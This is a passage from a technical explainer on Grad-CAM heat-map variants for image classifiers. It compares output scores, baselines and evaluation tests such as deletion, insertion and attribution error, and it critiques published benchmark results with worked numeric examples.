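Suppose the zebra classifier also has a teapot class with a constant logit of 0. The mean baseline weights horse and teapot equally and gives the map (2, 1.5). The maximum baseline uses only the horse and gives (2, 0). The log-sum-exp baseline gives the horse 95% of the weight, so the map is (2, 0.14). With this last baseline, Δ_k is the log-odds apart from a constant, so the map has the same pattern as Grad-CAM on the probability, without the fading.

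The mean baseline behaves differently when there are many classes. With 998 classes like the teapot, the horse would be one of 999 rivals, and the map would be almost the same as the plain logit map, (2, 3). Piland and colleagues recommend the mean for such networks because it varies least from case to case. It is stable because it gives almost no weight to any single rival, including the one the network nearly predicted.

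On 5,000 ImageNet images and four ordinary networks, the mean version was practically identical to Grad-CAM, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 between maps scaled from 0 to 1. For the maximum version, the difference ranged from 0.031 to 0.094. Piland and colleagues count the close match as a success. It is also what one would expect, because Δ_k with the mean baseline equals C/(C − 1) times the gap between y_k and the average of all logits, and ordinary training leaves that average nearly independent of the feature map. (They state that the gradient of one logit equals minus the sum of the others' gradients. That is true of probabilities but not of logits in general. If it were, the mean baseline could never change the map.)

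The mean version is more useful for a network that someone has manipulated. Piland and colleagues fine-tuned each network for one epoch, adding a loss that pushed its heat maps towards the edges of the image. On a 7 × 7 grid, the target had 28 bright cells around the border and a dark centre. They chose this amount of brightness to match the typical spread of maps from networks trained with human annotations. In a separate test on recognising fake irises, accuracy did not reveal the manipulation, as models trained with the misleading target scored 97.7% and models trained with human annotations scored 97.2%.

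They then measured how far each method's maps changed between the original and the manipulated ImageNet networks. Lower values mean more resistance.

| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| DiffGradCAM, maximum | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| DiffGradCAM, log-sum-exp | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
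| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |

The mean version changed much less than Grad-CAM on three networks and slightly more on ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM++, which explains a single logit but gives more weight to positive gradients, changed about as little as the mean version on those three networks. So a method can get a low value in this test without subtracting a baseline.

A low value does not show that a map is faithful, either. A map that never changed would score a perfect zero even if fine-tuning had altered what the network uses, which a faithful map should reflect. The extra loss targeted ordinary class activation maps, but someone who knew that the user relied on DiffGradCAM could train the network against its maps instead, and shift invariance would not protect against that.

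### The ReST score

Cai proposes combining the logit with the logarithm of the probability, in a score called ReST (Residual Softmax Target-Class):

U = y_k + log p_k

Its Grad-CAM map before the ReLU is

L_k + Σ_(j≠k) p_j · (L_k − L_j)

The first term keeps the map from vanishing when the network is confident, and the sum reduces the credit for features that support other likely classes. In Cai's examples, ReST highlighted the axolotl and distinguished the tiger cat from the boxer.

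The balance between the two terms depends on the model's confidence. The weights in the sum add up to 1 − p_k, so for a prediction with p_k = 0.99 the map is almost the plain logit map. In the original zebra example, ReST gives (2.24, 3), and the shared head shape is still brighter than the stripes. ReST is also not shift-invariant, because adding t to every logit adds t to U. The manipulation of the VGG19 would affect it too.

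Cai used ReST in the comparison of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM described earlier, so those measurements do not automatically apply to maps of the logit.

### Choosing a score

The maps in the table are for the zebra classifier with the teapot class. "Fades" means the whole map shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident.

| Score | Question it answers | Map | Changes if all logits shift | Fades |
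|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | What raises the zebra score? | (2, 3) | Yes | No |
| Probability | What makes a zebra more probable than the likely alternatives? | (0.22, 0.02) | No | Yes |
| Log-odds, or log-sum-exp baseline | The same, measured in logits | (2, 0.14) | No | No |
| Logit minus the horse logit | Why a zebra and not a horse? | (2, 0) | No | No |
| Logit minus the mean of the others | Why a zebra and not an average class? | (2, 1.5) | No | No |
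| ReST | A mixture of the logit's and the probability's questions | (2.25, 3.02) | Yes | No |

The log-odds or the difference from a named rival class is the best score to use when explaining a softmax classifier's decision. Lerma and Lucas generally favour the probability, because training optimises it, but they accept the logit for Grad-CAM because of the fading. They recommend the probability for integrated methods, which the fading affects less. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the reverse: CAM-based methods did better with probabilities and integration-based methods with logits. The theory establishes what each score explains, but it evidently doesn't predict which score works best with a given method.

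The plain logit remains the right choice when the network has no softmax. In a network with a separate sigmoid for each label, as in many medical classifiers that can detect several findings at once, the logit is already the log-odds of the label being present, and a change in it changes the predicted probability regardless of the other logits.

The logit map is also suitable for locating everything that supports a class, including features shared with other classes. A zebra map that leaves out the head because horses have similar heads explains well why the network did not choose "horse", but it outlines the zebra poorly. In a network with a pooled linear head, the logit map also divides the score exactly among the locations, and the user can subtract another class's raw map later if the comparison matters.

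## How the variants compare when tested

The axioms show which variants can credit an unused location or give the wrong total, but not how much these errors matter on trained networks. This is hard to measure because the correct heat map is unknown, except for heads simple enough to work out by hand. Tests therefore compare the map with something observable, such as the drop in score when part of the image is removed, and the choice of test can determine which method performs best.

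### Four ways to test a heat map

A deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those brightest in the heat map, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. A smaller area is better, because the probability should drop early if the map highlights the pixels the network relied on. An insertion test starts from an image without content and restores the brightest pixels first, so a larger area is better.

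Both tests use only the order of the pixels. Multiplying a map by ten or adding a constant to it does not change its score, so unlike the average-drop tests, these tests do not directly reward overall brightness. For the same reason, they cannot detect credits of the wrong size.

Localisation tests compare the map with a box or outline that a person drew around the object. Cui and Fan point out that these tests assume that people recognise objects in the best possible way and that the network has learned to do the same. If a map misses the object, the fault may lie with the explanation method or with the network. Hamilton and colleagues say that overlap between the map and the marked object is not a direct measure of an explanation's quality, though it matters for transferring object labels from one image to another.

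In the dead-zone experiment, VGG-16 could not use one part of its input, the dead zone, so any credit a heat map gave to that part was an error. The experiment tests only the dummy axiom, that unused inputs should get no credit, so a blank map would pass.

The last kind of test measures completeness error, the gap between the sum of the credits and f(A) − f(b). Hamilton and colleagues call it inefficiency, and Cui and Fan call it attribution error. The test requires no annotations or altered images, but it doesn't account for where the credits are.

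### The background inside a deletion test

A deletion test has to replace the removed pixels with some background, which gives an advantage to maps computed with the same background.

The effect appears with just two locations if the test removes locations of the feature map instead of pixels. Suppose the head is f(A) = A1 + A2 and the activations are (3, 2). With a zero background, the credits, computed as exact Shapley values, are (3, 2), so location 1 is brighter. With the background b = (2.5, 0), which might come from a blurred copy of the image, the exact Shapley values are (0.5, 2), so location 2 is brighter.

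The deletion test removes the brighter location first and then the other. When the removed values are replaced with zeros, the scores are 5, 2 and 0 for the first map and 5, 3 and 0 for the second. The table gives the area under each curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1.

| Fill-in used by the test | Map with a zero background | Map with background b | Better map (smaller area) |
|---|---|---|---|
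| Zero | 2.25 | 2.75 | Zero background |
| b | 4.125 | 3.375 | Background b |

Both rows use the same network, input and two maps, but changing the fill-in reverses the maps' ranking. This is a small-scale version of the finding, described earlier for pixel-level Integrated Gradients, that a blurred baseline did particularly well when the test also used blurring.

The shape of the removed area also matters. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, 2026) compared 11 methods on 5,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the results for six of them on a ResNet-50.

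| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 |
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 0.320 | 0.055 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.279 | 0.038 |
| Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 |
| Integrated Gradients in random directions | 0.149 | 0.082 |

Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all 11 methods and the worst deletion score. Integrating in random directions gave the worst insertion score, but its deletion score was half of Grad-CAM's (lower is better). This is probably because deleting pixels in the order ranked by a pixel-level map scatters the gaps over the image. The resulting speckle is unlike anything in the training data and can lower the predicted probability even if the pixels were unimportant. With Grad-CAM's coarse map, the deletion test removes whole patches and leaves the rest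 of the image intact. Inserting whole patches helps the insertion score because a recognisable piece of the object appears early.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. On a vision transformer, Grad-CAM again had the best insertion score but came fourth in deletion. On microscope images of blood cells, it came last in both tests.

The benchmark also shows that an average rank can be uninformative. Grad-CAM's average rank on the ResNet-50 is 4.5, from ranks of 1, 11, 1, 1, 3 and 10 on six measures. Two of the three first places come from columns that match each other for every method, so the average apparently includes one result twice.

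The benchmark rescales every map to the range from 0 to 1 before computing any measure. Rescaling does not affect insertion and deletion, but it does affect infidelity, which depends on the size of the credits. The rescaled Integrated Gradients maps were no longer complete, so the infidelity figures quoted earlier are even less informative about completeness.

None of these numbers measures the effect of a single choice in Grad-CAM's design, because Grad-CAM and pixel-level Integrated Gradients differ in the layer, the averaging, the background and the path.

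### Image search with and without integration

Hamilton and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. They tested explanations of image similarity on two annotated photo datasets, Pascal VOC and MSCOCO. For each validation image, they picked an object at random and found a training image with an object of the same class. The score to explain was the cosine similarity of the two images' pooled features.

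They computed the features with four networks: DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, VGG-11 and a network trained without labels by the MoCo v2 method. To measure faithfulness, they blurred the 30% of pixels ranked highest in a map and recorded the effect on the similarity, so higher values are better. The table gives their Pascal VOC results for Grad-CAM, the Search Activation Map (SAM) and IG SAM, which integrates the gradient on the feature map.

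| Network | Faithfulness: Grad-CAM | SAM | IG SAM | Inefficiency: Grad-CAM | SAM | IG SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 12.8 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 14.9 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| VGG-11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 4.20 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

IG SAM was more faithful than Grad-CAM on every network, by roughly a third to two thirds, and its credits came close to the correct total. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for regions of the image by sampling, was even more faithful, with scores from 0.14 to 0.30. It has to run the network far more times, and it masks parts of the image, as the test does.

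At the layer that feeds the pooling, the gradient of cosine similarity is the same at every location within a channel. Averaging it therefore has no effect, and Grad-CAM agrees with the activation-times-gradient map. This means the result doesn't test the effect of averaging, and the difference between Grad-CAM and IG SAM must come from the background, the path or the final processing of the maps.

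IG SAM cannot have used a zero background, because its credits for cosine similarity would then add up to zero and the gap would be about as large as the similarity itself, not 0.02. It presumably used the features of a blurred image, as Hamilton and colleagues' sampling method for feature maps does. Consistent with this, the two methods have the same faithfulness to two decimal places on all four networks. If so, IG SAM had an advantage because it used the same background as the test, while Grad-CAM implicitly used zero.

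Grad-CAM's unprocessed map sums to zero for cosine similarity, and two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so its inefficiency, the gap between the map's sum and that difference, cannot exceed 2. The value of 12.8 must come from a map after further steps, such as the ReLU and the enlargement to image size, or from a gap in different units, so it does not show that IG SAM is 640 times as accurate.

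Another test separates completeness from faithfulness using pairwise maps, which link locations in the query to locations in the search result. Hamilton and colleagues selected an object in the query, used the map to find its counterpart in the result, covered everything else and measured the remaining similarity.

| Network | Faithfulness of pairwise maps: SAM | IG SAM | Inefficiency: SAM | IG SAM |
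|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| VGG-11 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

Integration reduced the completeness error by a factor of 6 to 10, but it did not improve the choice of regions, as faithfulness stayed the same or fell slightly.

### The same comparison on a classifier

Cosine similarity is an unusually bad case for Grad-CAM because the score is undefined for a zero background. An ordinary classifier's score is defined there, and with a pooled linear head, integration does not change the last layer's map of a logit. The image-search results therefore probably overstate what integration would gain at the last layer of a ResNet classifier. They also don't cover heads with several fully connected layers, where both averaging and integration can make a difference.

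*BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that learns which baseline to use. The appendix of its 2024 preprint includes a simpler variant, ACT-IG, which applies Integrated Gradients to the last layer's feature map. The table compares ACT-IG with Grad-CAM on eight tests, using a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet.

| Test | Better | Grad-CAM | ACT-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative perturbation (least important pixels removed first) | Higher | 56.41 | 55.41 |
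| Positive perturbation (most important pixels removed first) | Lower | 17.82 | 17.39 |
| Insertion | Higher | 48.14 | 47.53 |
| Deletion | Lower | 13.97 | 13.72 |
| Average drop | Lower | 17.87 | 17.21 |
| Share of images whose confidence rises | Higher | 36.69 | 36.54 |
| Information curve for the probability | Higher | 76.91 | 76.85 |
| Information curve for the accuracy | Higher | 74.36 | 75.48 |

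The two information curves plot the class probability or the accuracy as parts of the image are gradually restored. Each method scores better on four tests, and no difference exceeds 1.2 points, as expected from the derivation for a network with a pooled linear head.

Adding integration steps barely changed the scores. Going from 10 to 100 steps raised ACT-IG's insertion score from 47.53 to 47.61 and lowered its deletion score from 13.72 to 13.65, while the running time rose from 209 to 496 milliseconds. If the gradient had been constant, the scores would not have changed, so the explained output probably contained a nonlinear step, such as a softmax.

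The choice of layer mattered more. Integrated Gradients on the pixels had a much worse insertion score (39.87) and average drop (37.52) than ACT-IG, but a slightly better deletion score (13.49), so the benefit of using a late layer depends on the test.

### Choosing the baseline by its score

The full BEE method (Baseline Exploration-Exploitation) starts from the observation that researchers agree neither on the best baseline nor on the best test. Barkan and colleagues consider five types of baseline for the feature map:

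- Normal: random noise centred on the actual activations.
- Uniform: random values between each channel's minimum and maximum.
- Blur: a blurred copy of the feature map.
- Constant: a single random value from each channel's range.
- Training data: the feature maps of 100 random training images, with the resulting heat maps averaged.

During training, BEE learns which type of baseline tends to score well for each kind of image on each test. For a new image, it draws eight baselines, computes a map from each and keeps the map with the best score. The table shows how often each type produced the best-scoring map on the ResNet-101.

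| Test | Normal | Uniform | Blur | Constant | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative perturbation | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Positive perturbation | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Insertion | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Deletion | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Average drop | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Share with rising confidence | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
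| Information curve, probability | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Information curve, accuracy | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Normal noise scored best most often on four tests, and uniform noise did on the other four. The best type differed between insertion and deletion, although both are supposed to measure which pixels the network relies on. It also varied between images on the same test, as Barkan and colleagues illustrate with a baboon and a basenji. If the maps came from the learned mixture, the table exaggerates the leading types' advantage, because BEE draws successful types more often and so gives them more chances to score best.

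The table is weaker evidence about backgrounds in the masking game, because BEE uses the baseline differently. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by A − b. BEE's published formula multiplies each gradient by the blended activation at that point of the path and then takes the average. For a linear head, many steps along the path give

credit(h,w) ∝ Σ_c u(c) · (A(c,h,w) + b(c,h,w))/2

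so the formula adds the baseline where the masking game subtracts it. With the head A1 + A2, A = (4, 1) and b = (4, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1), because location 1 is no different from the background. BEE's formula gives (4, 0.5). The baseline acts more like a disturbance of the feature map than like a state to compare it with.

BEE outperformed all the competing methods on all eight tests, but it selects each map using the same test that is then used to score it. It also makes eight attempts per image, compared with one for Grad-CAM, and its advantage grows with the number of attempts. Without any tuning to the individual image, increasing the number of baselines from eight to 64 improved the deletion score from 11.19 to 8.47 and the insertion score from 51.15 to 53.12. A variant that ignores the image when choosing the baseline type still scored 50.19 for insertion, compared with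 47.53 for ACT-IG, so most of the gain does not depend on learning which baseline suits which image.

Barkan and colleagues report that the trends stayed the same when they replaced the tests' usual black fill-in with others. This is unsurprising for BEE, because it can select a map that suits any fill-in.

Selecting the background by score is reasonable if the aim is to find a mask that does well on a particular test. It is a poor way to explain a prediction, because the background determines which comparison the map describes. The highest-scoring background may be noise for one image and a blurred copy for the next. It may also differ between insertion and deletion, which would give two different maps of the same prediction.

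### Attribution error as the only yardstick

Cui and Fan conclude that researchers should stop using localisation and deletion tests and judge maps by attribution error alone. Besides their objection to human outlines, they argue that much of the information in an input lies in the relationships between its parts, and that removing parts destroys those relationships. Their example is a man and a woman who have a child. Without the man there would be no child, so a deletion test would give him all the credit, although the woman was just as necessary.

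A head that outputs the smaller of two activations behaves the same way, because removing either one lowers the score to 0. The measured drops are correct, but it is a mistake to treat each one as a separate credit. The Shapley value also uses these changes, but it averages them over all orders, so each activation gets half the credit. The example therefore shows a problem with tests that remove only one activation, not with removal in general.

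Attribution error needs no fill-in apart from the method's own baseline, and it applies to any layer. In experiments on the object detector DETR and on a VGG network, Cui and Fan found small errors at every layer they examined, including early layers whose maps looked poor to the human eye. They argue that such maps correctly show how far the network had processed the image by that point. Errors tended to be smaller at late layers, where the remaining computation is closer to linear.

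Attribution error checks only the total of a heat map's values, not how that total is divided among locations. In the earlier example with min(x1, x2), the Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide a score of 1 differently, yet both have zero attribution error. So would (0, 1) or even (100, −99), since each sums to 1. XGrad-CAM's map for the first worked example also has zero error, even though most of its attribution is at the unused location.

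For Integrated Gradients, the error mainly measures numerical accuracy. Completeness guarantees that the error approaches zero as the number of steps grows, even if the chosen background makes no sense. The error is therefore useful for checking the program, but not for deciding which of two methods is better when both are complete by design.

Cui and Fan rely on both attribution error and a separate view of what an explanation should show. They criticise ODAM for explaining DETR at the output of its ResNet instead of at the later transformer layers, because only the late features contain the results of all the network's processing of the image. Attribution error alone would not favour either layer.

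Checking the total for many partial masks would also test how the attribution is distributed. Infidelity and SLOC do this, and the completeness theorem also concerns a whole set of perturbations. But someone then has to choose the masks and the fill-in, and the result depends on those choices, which Cui and Fan wanted to avoid. A sensible compromise is to require a small attribution error from any method presented as complete, and to use other tests to judge how it distributes the attribution.

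### What a published heat map should state

The name "Grad-CAM" does not specify several of these choices, so readers can interpret or reproduce a heat map only if its caption or methods section states them.

| Choice | What to state |
|---|---|
| Layer | Its name and grid size, and whether the activations come before or after the ReLU |
| Background | Where it is set (image or feature map), its values, and the score it receives |
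| Output score | Logit, probability, log-odds or a difference, and for which classes |
| Pooling | Whether the method averages gradients over locations |
| Path | What moves from background to input, the number of steps and the sampling rule |
| Rescaling | Any ReLU, how the map was enlarged, and what its values were divided by |
| Total | The sum of the credits before the ReLU and rescaling, next to the score difference |

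Cui and Fan display their maps in a good way. They divide each map by its largest absolute value, which keeps zero at zero, and show positive credits in red, negative credits in blue and zero in white. They include a colour bar and print the outputs for the baseline and the actual image under the map. They warn that the colours are comparable only within one image. If the divisor were also printed, readers could compare maps across images, as long as the maps explain the same kind of score.

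Readers of test results likewise need to know what replaced the removed pixels, what share of pixels was removed, and whether the score is for the true class or the class the network predicted. If the method chose among several maps, readers also need to know how many it tried and whether it used the same test to choose.

A caption for an integrated map on VGG-16 might read: "This map explains the zebra logit minus the horse logit, using the last convolutional layer after ReLU (14 × 14). The background is the feature map of a blurred copy of the image. The score is 6.1, the background score is 0.4, and the credits sum to 5.6. Gradients were sampled at the right end of each of 50 equal steps and were not averaged over locations. The map was enlarged bilinearly and divided by 0.9, with no final ReLU." A caption for a standard Grad-CAM map could read: "This map explains the zebra logit, using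 the last convolutional layer after ReLU (14 × 14). The background is a zero feature map. The gradient was computed once, at the actual image, and averaged over locations. The map was passed through a final ReLU, enlarged bilinearly and divided by its maximum." To be complete, the second caption would also need the score, the background's score and the sum before the final ReLU.
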